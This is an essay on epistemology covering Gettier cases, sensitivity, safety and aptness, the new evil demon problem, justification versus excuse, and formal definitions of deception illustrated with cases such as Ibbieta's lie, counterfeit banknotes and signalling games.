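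Some philosophers would explain Harman's verdict by saying that knowledge requires the absence of defeaters. A defeater is a truth that would destroy a person's justification if they learned it, and the fact that officials have denied the leader's death might be one. But some truths are misleading. In an example by Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson, someone sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to the witness, Tom's mother has said that Tom was thousands of miles away and that his twin brother John was in the library. She is delusional, and John does not exist. It is true that she said it, and learning this would shake the witness's confidence, but surely the witness knows that Tom took the book.

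### Sensitivity and safety

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge must be sensitive to the facts. A person's belief that p is sensitive if they would not have believed p had it been false. This condition is similar to Lewis's test for seeing but less demanding, because it concerns only what would happen if p were false, while Lewis's test covers a whole range of different scenes.

All three test cases fail. Dylan would have chosen the jack of hearts whatever the top card was. The clock would have shown 9:12 at 9:13. If Gris had stayed with his cousin, Ibbieta would still have sent the soldiers to the cemetery.

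Saul Kripke found an awkward result by adding colour to the barn example. Suppose Henry is looking at a red barn in a district where all the real barns are red and all the fakes are green, but he doesn't know that colour distinguishes them. If there had been no red barn in front of him, he would not have believed there was one, so his belief that he sees a red barn is sensitive. But if there had been no real barn there, he might have seen a green fake and believed it was a barn, so his belief that he sees a barn is not sensitive. It would be very odd if Henry could know that he sees a red barn without knowing that he sees a barn.

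If knowledge requires sensitivity, nobody can know that they are not the victim of a thorough deception. George can see his hands, and he would have noticed if he had lost them. But if a demon had taken his hands and made him believe he still had them, he would also believe that there was no such demon. The condition therefore implies that George knows he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't a handless victim of the demon. Most philosophers who have considered this combination reject it, and reject sensitivity as well. The condition also can't help explain mathematical knowledge, because a truth of arithmetic could not have been false. *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that Nozick conceded this.

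Ernest Sosa suggested safety as a replacement in 1999. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have held it when it was false, meaning that it is true in all nearby possible situations in which they hold it. George's belief that no demon is deceiving him is safe if demons are not a real danger where he lives. The beliefs in the three test cases are not safe either, since Dylan's card could easily have been somewhere else in the deck, the person could easily have looked at the clock a minute later, and Gris could easily have made up with his cousin.

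It is hard to say how much risk of error makes a true belief lucky. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two definitions. Mark Heller counts a true belief as lucky if it is false in even one of the possible situations that matter. Duncan Pritchard's 2005 definition requires it to be false in most of the nearby situations in which the person forms it in the same way. If the nearby situations are the 100 nights when the intruder fixes the light at "shut" in the afternoon, the guard's belief that the door is shut is false on only 20 of them. The guard is then lucky on the other 80 nights by Heller's definition but not by Pritchard's. Heller's answer seems better here, because the light shows "shut" on these nights whether or not the door is shut.

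A belief can meet even a strict version of safety when a deceiver has rigged the evidence for it. Suppose the intruder is already inside the building. He fixes the light at "shut" and also bolts the door so that nobody comes to look. The guard's belief that the door is shut could not easily have been false, so it is safe. It is not sensitive, though, because the light would have shown "shut" even if the door had been open. Sensitivity gives the right result this time, because the guard is relying on a light that no longer responds to the door. A defender of safety could reply that the belief is unsafe if the same light could easily mislead the guard on another night.

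Juan Comesaña's objection to safety involves a deception that never takes place. The host of a Halloween party has Judy direct guests to the house, but plans to move the party if she sees Michael, whom the host wants to avoid. Michael never comes. One guest nearly wears a realistic Michael costume but decides against it, and Judy gives him correct directions. He could easily have ended up with a false belief about where the party was, yet Comesaña thinks the guest knows. A defender of safety can reply that the costume is not a nearby possibility in the relevant sense, but must then explain what that sense is.

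This guest is like the guard on a night when the intruder waits beside the switch and never uses it. But the intruder would use it if the door were open, and the guard relies on the light to find out whether it is. Judy's arrangement is meant to mislead someone else and would mislead the guest only if he dressed up as that person. That may be why it is easier to say that the guest knows.

### Aptness

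Sosa's later theory compares a believer to an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, and adroit if the archer shot skilfully. It is apt if it hits the target because of the archer's skill. A skilful shot can hit the target without being apt, for example, if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another happens to blow it back. In the same way, a belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if the person formed it skilfully, and apt if it is true because of that skill. Sosa identifies knowledge with apt belief.

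Dylan's belief is accurate but not adroit. The person reading the clock does everything properly, but the clock is broken, and the belief is true only because of when the person looked. Ibbieta's lie would have given the officers a false belief, but Gris's quarrel with his cousin happened to make it true. In both the clock case and the lie case, the belief is accurate and adroit but not apt, because its truth is not due to the believer's competence. A lucky guess is not even adroit.

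Henry's case is harder to classify. His belief seems to be true because of his good eyesight, and Sosa accepts that he knows he is looking at a barn. Henry lacks only the further achievement that Sosa calls reflective knowledge. Other supporters of the theory reply that Henry loses his ability to recognise barns when he enters a district full of fakes, or that he keeps it but owes his success more to luck. They disagree about how far a skill depends on its surroundings, and the comparison with archery doesn't settle that question.

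### Deceivers and accidents

The next table compares how the conditions apply to the three test cases.

| Condition | Lucky guess | Stopped clock | Ibbieta's lie | Deceiver and accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Fails | Passes | Passes | Alike |
| No false premise | Passes | Fails if "the clock is going" counts as a premise | Fails, because the officers rely on his honesty | Different where the believer relies on someone's honesty |
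| Causal link | Fails | Fails | Fails, because the officers are wrong about the connection | Alike |
| Sensitivity | Fails | Fails | Fails | Alike |
| Safety | Fails | Fails | Fails | Alike, unless one of them also keeps the belief true |
| Aptness | Fails: no skill | Fails: skill, but success by luck | Fails: skill, but success by luck | Alike |

None of these conditions mentions anyone's purpose, so a mechanism that behaved like the deceiver could replace the deceiver without changing the results for sensitivity and safety, as with Lewis's censor. Frost could replace even the intruder who bolts the door, by freezing both the switch and the latch. The practical difference is that frost would make the door match the light only by coincidence, while the intruder has a reason to do so.

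The no-false-premise condition is a partial exception. If another prisoner had mistaken a gravedigger for Gris and honestly told the officers that Gris was in the cemetery, they would be right to think that the prisoner believed what he said and wrong only to think that he knew it. With Ibbieta, they are wrong on both points. But they lack knowledge in either case, so the extra error helps to describe the lie but doesn't make their true belief any luckier.

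### Knowledge from a false premise

A person can gain knowledge by reasoning from a false premise. Ted Warfield, who began the recent debate about this in 2005, gives the example of a man with a meeting at seven in the evening. His watch shows 2:58, so he concludes that he is not late, but the time is actually 2:57. His premise that it is exactly 2:58 is false, yet he surely knows that he is not late. Turri reports in *Knowledge From Falsehood* that people do attribute knowledge in such cases.

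In Peter Klein's example, he believes his secretary told him on Friday that he has an appointment on Monday, and he concludes that he has one. He does have one, and the secretary did tell him, but on Thursday. Klein adds that he has forgotten being on campus on Thursday, so if he did not believe the secretary told him on Friday, he would not believe the secretary had told him at all.

Klein lists seven conditions under which a false belief can produce knowledge in this way. In outline, the person must have formed the false belief properly and must rely on it in reaching the conclusion. The false belief must support the conclusion and entail some truth that supports it too, and the person's original evidence must support that truth as well. For example, the false belief "the secretary told me on Friday" entails the truth "the secretary told me", which is enough for Klein's account.

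These conditions seem to count Gettier's first case as knowledge. Smith falsely believes that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. This entails that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, which is true and supported by Smith's evidence. Klein needs a further condition to exclude this case, and one about defeaters, which he has also defended, would do so. Smith would have no reason left for his conclusion if he learned that Jones was not getting the job, whereas Klein would still have good reason to expect an appointment if he learned that the secretary had spoken to him on Thursday.

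Montminy, in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, agrees that the people in these examples know their conclusions but denies that the falsehood produces the knowledge. The man with the watch also has good reason to believe that it is about three o'clock, which is true and is all he needs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about Klein's example, because it is hard to see how someone could believe that the secretary told him on Friday without also believing that the secretary told him. Someone who believes both is like Smith in the café, with one false reason and one true one.

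Luzzi (2019), in *Inferential Knowledge from Falsehood*, defends Warfield against Montminy. If the watch had been exactly right, we would naturally say that the man reasoned from the exact time. It would be strange if a one-minute error he can't detect meant that he was reasoning from something else. This is a good point about how people think, but both sides agree that he knows he isn't late. They disagree about which of his beliefs gives him that knowledge.

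The useful test is whether a person's grounds would survive if they learned that the premise was false. The man who learns that his watch is a minute fast still has excellent grounds for thinking that he is not late. Someone who learns that a clock has stopped has no grounds left for thinking that it is 9:12, although nothing now counts against it either. A lie is worse, because discovering it can give a person reason to reject the true belief. An officer who found out that Ibbieta was lying would have had reason to think that Gris was not in the cemetery, since a man protecting a comrade would hardly name the real hiding place. The officer would probably have called off the search and missed Gris.

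## False beliefs held for good reasons

Ibbieta's lie turned out to be true, but most successful lies leave even careful people with false beliefs. Suppose a customer hands a £20 note to Agnes, a shopkeeper. She feels the paper, holds the note up to the light to find the watermark, and compares it with another from the till. Everything matches, so she believes the note is genuine, but it is an excellent counterfeit. In the shop next door, Ruth makes the same checks on a genuine note and forms the same belief.

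Ruth knows that her note is genuine, and Agnes doesn't know that hers is. But Agnes was just as careful, so the two beliefs may seem equally justified. Whether they are depends on what justification is, and philosophers have mostly debated this using a case where the deception goes much further than one counterfeit note.

### The new evil demon problem

René Descartes imagined a demon that gave him all his experiences, and asked how he could know he was not its victim. In 1983, Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen used the same demon to raise a question about justification instead of knowledge, and Cohen developed it in a paper the following year. Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* gives a modern version. Vicki floats in a vat of nutrients while a computer gives her exactly the experiences of an ordinary woman walking around a park. Nothing near her is as it seems, and she has no way of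 finding out.

Suppose the computer copies Ruth's morning instead. Vicki seems to feel the paper and see the watermark, and she believes she is holding a genuine note, but there is no note, shop or light. Vicki knows nothing about her surroundings, yet most philosophers who have discussed such cases think her beliefs are just as justified as Ruth's.

This judgement conflicts with process reliabilism, a theory that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* states it, a belief is justified if and only if it meets two conditions:

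- The processes that produced it are reliable in the kind of environment in which the person formed it.
- The person has no other reliable process that, if they had used it as well, would have led them not to hold the belief.

A reliable process produces mostly true beliefs. The condition about other processes makes carelessly formed beliefs unjustified. If Agnes had an ultraviolet lamp under the counter that would have exposed the counterfeit, but didn't bother to switch it on, her belief would be unjustified.

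Vicki has no lamp, and nearly all her beliefs about her surroundings are false. Unreliable processes produced them, so reliabilism implies that they are unjustified. The argument against reliabilism is that Ruth's beliefs are justified and Vicki's are equally justified, so a belief can be justified without coming from a reliable process.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the notes that customers offer Agnes is fake, and that every note passes her checks. She is then right about 9,999 of every 10,000 notes, and reliabilism counts all these beliefs as justified, including the false one. But if a gang floods the town with counterfeits until six notes in ten are fake, she will be right only 40% of the time, and reliabilism will count even her true beliefs as unjustified, although she has noticed nothing and makes the same checks as before. Reliabilism also leaves it unclear when her beliefs stop being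 justified. If the gang has reached only her street, whether they are justified depends on whether her "kind of environment" is the street or the country.

### Reliabilist replies

Some reliabilists deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified. Ernest Sosa called this the heroic response, and Graham lists Sanford Goldberg, Thomas Senor and Jack Lyons among its defenders, though Goldberg has since changed his mind. They reason that justification is supposed to be a good way of reaching the truth, and Vicki has no chance of reaching it. But nothing seems to be wrong with how she thinks. If she were irrational, we should be able to point to the step where she went wrong, and she took the same steps as Ruth. People who give this reply usually grant that Vicki is rational, so they need to explain how a rational belief can be unjustified.

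In 1986 Goldman proposed instead that a process must be reliable in "normal worlds", the possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. We believe that the senses are a good guide to what is around us, so Vicki's trust in hers is justified. But this makes justification depend on whatever we happen to believe. If everyone wrongly thought that a certain pen always detected counterfeit paper, the pen would be reliable in normal worlds, and Agnes would be justified in relying on a useless pen. Goldman gave up the view two years later, partly because of an example he credited to Cohen. In a world with clairvoyance waves, people might detect their surroundings by clairvoyance as accurately as we do by light. Surely their beliefs could be justified, although clairvoyance is not reliable in normal worlds.

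Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer proposed in 2005 that a process must be reliable in the believer's home world, meaning the environments that give the believer's thoughts their content. On their view, nobody can think about banknotes without some connection to banknotes. A mind that had spent its whole life in a vat could not have Ruth's thoughts, and so could not be her exact counterpart.

Juan Comesaña pointed out that the demon's deception can start late. Suppose Ruth lives normally until the day after her thirtieth birthday, when the demon takes over. Under home-world reliabilism, her new beliefs are still justified. That seems right, but it means that the start of a total deception made no difference to her justification. Oddly, it also means that Ruth would be right if she thought "my beliefs about this shop are justified", but wrong if she then inferred that reliable processes were producing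 them. Even if a lifelong victim cannot have Ruth's thoughts, that victim presumably has some thoughts, and it is hard to imagine what they could be reliably right about.

Another reply is that "justified" has two senses. In 1988 Goldman called a belief strongly justified if it came from a process that is reliable where the person used it, and weakly justified if the process was unreliable but the person was blameless. Ruth's belief is strongly justified and Vicki's weakly. Laurence BonJour objected that the original judgement was that Vicki is *as* justified as Ruth, not that she has a lesser kind of justification. If Goldman had counted all blameless beliefs as weakly justified, Ruth and Vicki would share that status, but so would somebody who had been brainwashed into trusting the note. Robert Audi argued that the beliefs of the demon's victims have more in their favour than blamelessness.

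Sosa's two senses of justification differ in where the process has to be reliable. A belief is "adroit-justified" if it comes from an ability that is reliable in our actual world, wherever the believer is, so we can truly call Vicki's beliefs justified. Graham objects that "our actual world" refers to the speaker's world, so Vicki would be saying something false if she called her own beliefs justified, even though we can truly say it of her. *A Challenge for Indexical Reliabilism* (2023) nevertheless counts Sosa's view among the more promising replies to the demon problem.

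Kent Bach and Mylan Engel instead distinguish between justified people and justified beliefs. They hold that Vicki is justified in believing what she does, although her belief is not justified. Jonathan Kvanvig and Christopher Menzel argue that this is a contradiction, because a person who is justified in believing something has a justified belief.

Several of these replies assume that being reliable somewhere else is enough to justify a belief here. Graham compares this to carrying Scottish banknotes in New Jersey, where they won't buy a coffee even though they would in Glasgow. Graham's objection also seems to apply to *A New Response to the New Evil Demon Problem* (Baysan 2017), which argues that reliabilism needs no alteration. On this approach, reliability is a disposition, which a process can keep even where conditions prevent it from showing, just as a glass packed in foam is still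 fragile.

Graham's own answer starts from biological functions. The heart has the function of pumping blood because past hearts were copied as a result of pumping blood. A heart that a surgeon keeps beating in a dish pumps no blood but may still be working exactly as it should. Similarly, Graham holds that perception has the function of producing reliably true beliefs, because it did so in the conditions in which it acquired its function. Vicki's perception is working as it should even in the vat, which gives her beliefs one grade of justification. Ruth's beliefs have a higher grade, because she is also in normal conditions.

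This is better than the banknotes, because success elsewhere is now part of what it means for perception to work properly here. But it helps only victims whose faculties acquired their function by getting things right. Graham accepts that if our own world turned out to be a demon world, our experiences would not justify our beliefs. Littlejohn, in *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, quotes the passage in which Cohen asks us to imagine that. Cohen thought our beliefs could clearly still be justified in such a world, because we would have every reason for them that we have now. So even the best reliabilist reply conflicts with Cohen's judgement about his original case.

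### Evidence and knowledge

Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is everything they know and nothing else. He therefore denies that Vicki has the same evidence as Ruth, and so rejects this reason for thinking her equally justified.

Kelly (2025), in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, sees advantages in the view that evidence consists of facts. Suppose a laboratory finds a known forger's DNA on Agnes's note. That fact is evidence about where the note came from, even though nobody saw the DNA and the scientists had to infer its presence. Jurors can also share this evidence. If evidence consisted of private experiences, two jurors could at best have similar evidence.

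Agnes does fairly well on Williamson's view, because she knows that her counterfeit has a watermark and that it matches the note from the till. Vicki does badly, because she has no watermark to know about.

In 2000 Williamson answered that someone in Vicki's position still knows how things *appear*, and that this is evidence for her beliefs. Kelly objects that people may rarely form beliefs about appearances. Agnes thinks about the note, not about how it looks to her. Kelly imagines two victims of the demon whose beliefs about their surroundings respond to appearances in the same sensible way. Only one of them also forms beliefs about the appearances, and it would be strange if that victim alone were rational. A defender could reply that people know how things appear without forming a separate belief about it, so the objection isn't decisive.

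By 2023 Williamson no longer held that the victim's evidence supports her false beliefs. Kelly considers this change a mistake and proposes that evidence includes what we know but is not limited to it. Vicki's experiences could then justify her beliefs even if she knows almost nothing.

Egeland (2018), in *The demon that makes us go mental*, argues that falsehoods can be evidence. His example is close to Agnes's. Claire collects ancient artefacts and owns a "Viking" ring that is a replica. She remembers the seller as honest, but he was a swindler. Her counterpart Blaire has the same memories, but her seller was honest and her ring is real. Littlejohn had argued that only Blaire can have the seller's honesty as evidence, since Claire's seller wasn't honest. Egeland replies that Claire's false belief about the seller supports her belief about the ring just as well as Blaire's true one does.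 The problem is that a person's evidence could then contradict itself. Egeland suggests that inconsistent propositions never count as evidence, but admits that this looks ad hoc unless somebody can give a reason for it.

Whatever evidence is, we can ask whether Agnes has enough of it. Cohen and Comesaña point out in *Rationality and Truth* that someone standing in the rain has better evidence of rain than someone who has heard about it from a reliable source, yet both can rationally believe that it is raining. Similarly, Ruth's evidence could be better than Agnes's or Vicki's, and theirs could still be strong enough to justify a belief.

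### Excused but not justified

Williamson also holds that a belief is fully justified only if it is knowledge. No false belief is knowledge, so on his view Agnes's belief is unjustified, even though she has an excellent excuse. He compares people like her to a competent surgeon who kills a patient because a disgruntled technician has switched the labels on two bottles. Nobody should blame the surgeon, but that doesn't mean the surgeon was justified in killing the patient.

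Madison, in *On Justifications and Excuses*, explains how this kind of excuse works before arguing against its use here. We start with a rule, such as "believe only what you know", and derive two more from it:

- Be the kind of person who is disposed to follow the original rule.
- Do what such a person would do in your situation.

Someone can follow both derived rules and still break the original. Madison imagines an anarchist who paints a perfect but illegal crosswalk on a street where jaywalking is against the law. A pedestrian who uses it breaks the law, but does what any law-abiding person would do. Agnes is in a similar position, because a person disposed to believe only what they know would have believed her note was genuine.

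Critics often object that brainwashed people are blameless too, but that Agnes's belief is clearly better than theirs. Littlejohn replies that brainwashed people have an exemption, not an excuse. Exemptions are for those who, like infants, lack the capacities that would make them responsible, while excuses are for people who have those capacities and usually work only if the person used them well. A surgeon who never looked at the label would have no excuse. We would therefore admire Agnes's care even if she were only excused, so our admiration can't show that her belief is justified.

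Williamson's own account has more trouble with damaged reasoning. In one of his cases, a device scrambles a woman's brain so that she reasons fallaciously to a conclusion that her evidence counts strongly against. He treats this as another sceptical scenario, with the interference at a slightly different point. Cohen and Comesaña reply that scrambling someone's brain interferes with her rationality, while changing her surroundings without her noticing does not. This seems right, since a forger who gives Agnes a perfect fake banknote does not make her any worse at reasoning about banknotes.

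Madison argues that we can discover the rules for belief by noticing what we properly criticise. We would have criticised Agnes if she had refused to believe that the note was genuine after it passed every check. Her actual belief is bad in that it is false, but bad things can happen without anyone doing wrong. Madison's example is a driver who runs over an invisible child. Since we can't properly criticise the demon's victims for their beliefs, Madison concludes that those beliefs follow the rules, whatever the rules are.

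But there is nothing to criticise in the pedestrian either, and we know the pedestrian broke the law because the law is written down. Nobody has written down a law for belief, so when we find nothing to criticise in a believer, the belief could equally be excused or justified.

Cohen and Comesaña (2013) give a better argument in *Williamson on Gettier Cases and Epistemic Logic*. The surgeon with the switched labels has an excuse because he *rationally* believed that he was doing the right thing. A surgeon who carelessly assumes that the nearest bottle holds the right drug also believes that he is doing the right thing, but nobody would excuse him. Likewise, if Agnes gives the fake to another customer as change, her excuse is that she had good reason to think it was genuine. Her excuse therefore depends on her false belief being rational. Littlejohn can accept that her belief was reasonable,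 since he thinks good excuses require this. He would deny only that every reasonable belief is justified.

Cohen and Comesaña's other argument asks what such a person should have believed instead. In *Rationality and Truth*, Alan and Bernard each wake up to find the ground wet and infer that it rained in the night. Alan is right. Bernard is wrong, because children have been playing with hoses. If it is irrational for Bernard to believe that it rained, he has three options:

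- He could believe that it didn't rain, but he has no evidence for that.
- He could suspend judgement, but all his evidence points to rain. To suspend judgement here and yet believe in cases like Alan's, he would have to guess when his evidence was misleading.
- There might be no rational attitude for him to take, but then people would face hopeless dilemmas whenever somebody moved their keys.

Likewise, Agnes can't follow a rule that requires her to doubt this note and trust the next one, because she can't tell them apart.

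Littlejohn thinks it is a mistake to look for rules that people can always follow, however ignorant or misled they are. That is reasonable if the rules are meant to define success in believing, but we already have the words "true" and "known" for that. We also need a word for what Agnes has and a careless shopkeeper lacks. Suppose one such shopkeeper, Colin, drops a note into his till without looking at it, and it happens to be genuine. His belief that it is genuine satisfies the rule "believe only what is true", which Littlejohn has defended, while Agnes's belief breaks it. Littlejohn could add other rules that Colin breaks, but they would have to be about using evidence well, and Agnes follows those. It seems better to call her belief justified but false.

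### Rationality as something people do

In *Can Deceived Subjects be Rational?*, June Lee looks for what rational people, deceived or not, have in common. In Lee's example, two detectives, Goodsmith and Badsmith, are searching a forest for a murderer. Each seems to see someone hide behind a tree and concludes that the murderer is there. Goodsmith does see someone, but a demon is deceiving Badsmith, and nobody is behind the tree. If only facts can be reasons, Badsmith lacks the kind of reason Goodsmith has. Lee proposes that rationality is a competence people exercise, so whether they are rational doesn't depend on facts they can't access.

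This sorts the shopkeepers well. Agnes and Ruth exercise their competence, and so does Vicki in her vat. Colin has the competence but doesn't use it, and a brainwashed shopkeeper may be unable to.

Lee doesn't settle what makes something a competence. If rational competence is an ability to reach the truth, like the skill of Sosa's archer in hitting the target, we have to ask in which environments it must do so, and all the reliabilists' problems come back. If it is an ability to respond properly to appearances, we have to explain "properly" without relying on what usually leads to truth.

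The proposal is also close to Williamson's recent position. According to Kelly, Williamson now thinks that we judge the demon's victims favourably because we notice their good cognitive dispositions, which are operating in bad circumstances. Lee and Williamson agree that Agnes exercised such dispositions, but Lee would say that this makes her belief rational, while Williamson counts it only as grounds for an excuse.

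### Deceivers and unlucky samples

Bernard's evidence misled him, though nobody intended it to. To see whether a deceiver makes a difference, we can give Agnes the same misleading evidence in different ways. Suppose she has a bag of 1,000 banknotes, 50 of which are misprints that the printing works released by accident and the bank won't accept. She draws 100 notes from the bag, and the bank's machine, which never makes a mistake, finds no misprints among them. She concludes that fewer than 4% of the notes in the bag are misprints, when in fact 5% are.

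In one version, Agnes draws the notes at random and is unlucky. A random sample of 100 would miss all 50 misprints only about once in 220 tries. In another, a dishonest clerk secretly swaps her sample for 100 notes he knows are good. In a third, nobody interferes, but the misprints are on heavier paper. They sink to the bottom when Agnes shakes the bag to mix the notes, and she draws from the top.

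| Theory | Unlucky random sample | Clerk swaps the sample | Misprints sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process reliabilism | Justified | Unjustified | Unjustified |
| Reliability in normal worlds or the home world | Justified | Justified | Justified |
| Goldman's two senses | Strongly justified | Weakly justified | Weakly justified |
| Support from what she knows | Strong | Weaker: she doesn't know that the sample came from her bag | Weaker: she doesn't know that the sample was random |
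| Only knowledge is justified | Excused | Excused | Excused |
| Rational competence | Rational | Rational | Rational |

The verdicts of process reliabilism depend on the clerk and the heavy paper being regular features of Agnes's environment. If the clerk cheats only once in a thousand samples, her method is still reliable overall, and her belief is justified even on the day he cheats.

Some of the theories distinguish the victim of a deceiver from someone with an unlucky sample. But none of them distinguishes a deceiver (the clerk) from an accident with the same effect (the heavy paper), and neither do the conditions for knowledge. The clerk's intentions determine who is to blame for Agnes's mistake, but not whether she was justified in making it.

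Deceivers can still affect a belief's justification in ways that heavy paper can't. Like the intruder who knew about the guard's ten o'clock test, forgers can adapt to shopkeepers' checks, for instance by adding a watermark. Process reliabilism implies that Agnes's beliefs could gradually lose their justification as forgers adapt, without her noticing. If justification depends instead on how things seem to her, hers doesn't change until she hears about the forgers. On this view, though, a convincing police warning would weaken her justification for trusting the next note even if there were no forgers in town.

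## Definitions of deception and the cases that test them

The clerk and the heavy paper misled Agnes equally, but only the clerk deceived her. To say why, we need a definition of deception. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have defined it by its effect on the victim, by what the deceiver is trying to do, and by the mechanism that makes misleading signals worth sending.

Five cases show where the definitions disagree:

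- Ibbieta lies to the officers about where Gris is, but what he says is true.
- John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. He has, but she went on a date with him last night.
- A moth the colour of bark rests on a tree trunk. A hungry bird looks at the trunk and sees only bark.
- An estate agent tells a customer that a flat has recently been renovated. It hasn't, but the agent honestly thinks it has.
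- The intruder has fixed the guardroom light at "shut", and the door happens to be shut.

Mary's reply is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a palter, a true statement meant to mislead.

### Effect

*Formalizing Deception*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines deception by its effect on a decision. In its example, Alice, a police officer, is interrogating Bob about a murder. She gains 1 point if she convicts him when he is guilty or lets him go when he is innocent, and loses 1 point if she gets it wrong. Judy has the same goal as Alice, but also knows whether Bob is guilty and how Alice's observations will affect her decision. A set of observations is deceptive if Judy would rather Alice decided without having made them.

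Suppose Bob is innocent and Alice, on the evidence so far, has a 30% chance of convicting him. Her expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Bob then admits that he was the last person seen with the victim, and the chance of a conviction rises to 60%. Alice's expected score falls to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so Judy would rather Alice had not heard the admission. By this definition the admission is deceptive, although Bob is innocent and telling the truth. The post accepts this result and calls such facts "inconvenient truths". It also accepts that if an innocent Bob invents an alibi more convincing than the real one, and Alice believes it, his lie isn't deceptive, because it makes her more likely to let him go.

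The definition applies to sets of observations because the effect of removing several together can't always be predicted from the effect of removing each one. Suppose two witnesses mistakenly identify Bob, and either would be enough to convict him. Removing one witness's testimony changes nothing, but removing both prevents the conviction, so the pair is deceptive although neither testimony is deceptive by itself. Or suppose Bob, flustered, says he was at home, then says he was at the pub. Removing either statement would resolve the contradiction. Removing both would leave him with no alibi, which might look just as bad, in which case each statement is deceptive but the pair is not.

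A commenter on the post objects with an example in which Alice wrongly believes that there is an invisible dragon in her garage. Bob tells her, also wrongly, that dragons cannot stand the smell of motor oil. Her car leaks oil all over the garage floor, so she concludes that there is no dragon. Bob's falsehood has made her beliefs more accurate, and the definition doesn't count it as deceptive. The commenter argues that Alice might reasonably want Bob never to lie to her, even when a lie would help, and that she can't express this preference using the definition. The post's defence is that Alice cares more about making correct decisions than about having an accurate picture of the world.

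That may be true of Alice, but it makes any harmful evidence deceptive. A false reading from a working light would also be deceptive if it led the guard to the wrong decision, even though only noise produced it.

*Algorithms of Deception!* also defines deception by its effect, but over many reports instead of one. It suggests that deception is communication that systematically makes a listener's predictions less accurate, when the same reasoning would work well on direct observations or honest reports. For example, suppose a process produces the numbers 1 to 4, with 4 coming up one time in 16. A reporter passes on every 4 but only a fifth of the other numbers. Out of 1,600 results, the listener hears about 100 fours and 300 other numbers, and concludes that 4 comes up a quarter of the time. Every report is true, and the reporter may sincerely believe that nothing is wrong with them.

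Another reporter never leaves anything out, but describes both 1 and 4 as "one or four". The 1,600 results include 800 ones and 100 fours, so this label covers 900 of them. A listener who divides those equally between the two numbers will think that 4 comes up 28% of the time. In both examples, the fault is in how the reporter selects or describes results, and nobody could find it by checking the reports one at a time.

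### Intention

The usual alternative is to look at what the deceiver is trying to do. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviews attempts to write this down in modal logic, which adds operators for belief, intention and similar attitudes to ordinary logic. Let B*ᵢ*p mean that person *i* believes p, and I*ᵢ*p that *i* intends to make p true. A definition that O'Neill gave in 2003 then says that *i* deceives *j* about p when:

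B*ᵢ*¬p ∧ I*ᵢ*B*ⱼ*p ∧ B*ⱼ*p

In words, *i* believes that p is false and intends *j* to believe p, and *j* does believe it. This definition covers Mary if p is "Mary has not seen Valentino this week", since she need not state p or say anything false. It excludes the honest estate agent, who believes that the flat has been renovated.

Heidenreich objects that this formula doesn't require *i* to have caused the belief. Suppose another estate agent, a beginner, dresses like an expert to impress a customer. The customer ignores the clothes but believes that the agent is an expert because a friend said so. All three parts of the formula are true, but the agent hasn't deceived the customer. Heidenreich therefore adds that a deceiver must provide the evidence that leads to the belief. No formula for deception in the review meets every condition that Heidenreich draws from the philosophical literature.

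The definitions also differ on whether an attempt to deceive must succeed to count as deception. In a joke from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Trofim asks Pavel where he is going, and Pavel says Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar for trying to make him think it is Minsk, when Trofim knows it is Pinsk. If Trofim is right, Pavel told the truth hoping that Trofim wouldn't believe it. The attempt failed, so it is deception only on a definition that includes failed attempts.

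In O'Neill's formula, "success" requires the victim to believe p, but does not require p to be false. If the officers believed Ibbieta's lie, all three parts of the formula are true and he deceived them. By the traditional definition he did not, because their belief was true. Heidenreich's own list of conditions also leaves out the falsity of p, though it starts from a dictionary definition that includes it.

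O'Neill's formula doesn't apply to the intruder who fixes the light. He wants the guard to believe that the door is shut, but he has no idea whether it will be, so he doesn't believe that it is open. In 1998 Firozabadi and colleagues offered four definitions by combining two choices. The deceiver either believes that p is false or merely doesn't believe that it is true, and either brings about the victim's belief or only attempts to. The loosest version is ¬B*ᵢ*p ∧ H*ᵢ*B*ⱼ*p, where H*ᵢ* means "*i* attempts to bring about". It covers the intruder on all 100 nights when he fixes the light, whether the door is open or shut. This version doesn't require the attempt to succeed, which is why Heidenreich rejects it, but also why it is useful for classifying observations by where they came from.

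### Signals that pay

The moth isn't trying to influence the bird's beliefs, so definitions that require intention exclude it. Many biologists still want to call camouflage and mimicry deception, so they need another way to distinguish deception from misleading accidents.

In David Lewis's simple model of communication, a sender knows the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an action that affects them both. In 2010 the philosopher Brian Skyrms used this model to define deception without mentioning minds. On his definition, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

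In *Toward a formal analysis of deceptive signaling* (2019), Don Fallis and Peter Lewis accept the general idea but argue that Skyrms got the details wrong. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. You lift the third cup and find nothing, so your probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the ball is under the first cup, you now assign a higher probability to a false state, that it is under the second. You have been misled by Skyrms's definition, even though you have learned something. Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

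Fallis and Lewis also think that Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with the wrong alternative. In one of their games, a female animal gets a payoff of 4 if she misleads a male about her type, 0 if he knows her type, and 12 if her signal tells him nothing. Skyrms compares the 4 with the 0 and concludes that she benefits from misleading him. But she would do much better by revealing nothing, and natural selection would make the misleading signal rarer. Her sending it may be an accident. Their definition requires a benefit that explains why the misleading signal occurs. It drops the requirement that the receiver lose by it, because people also tell lies for the listener's own good.

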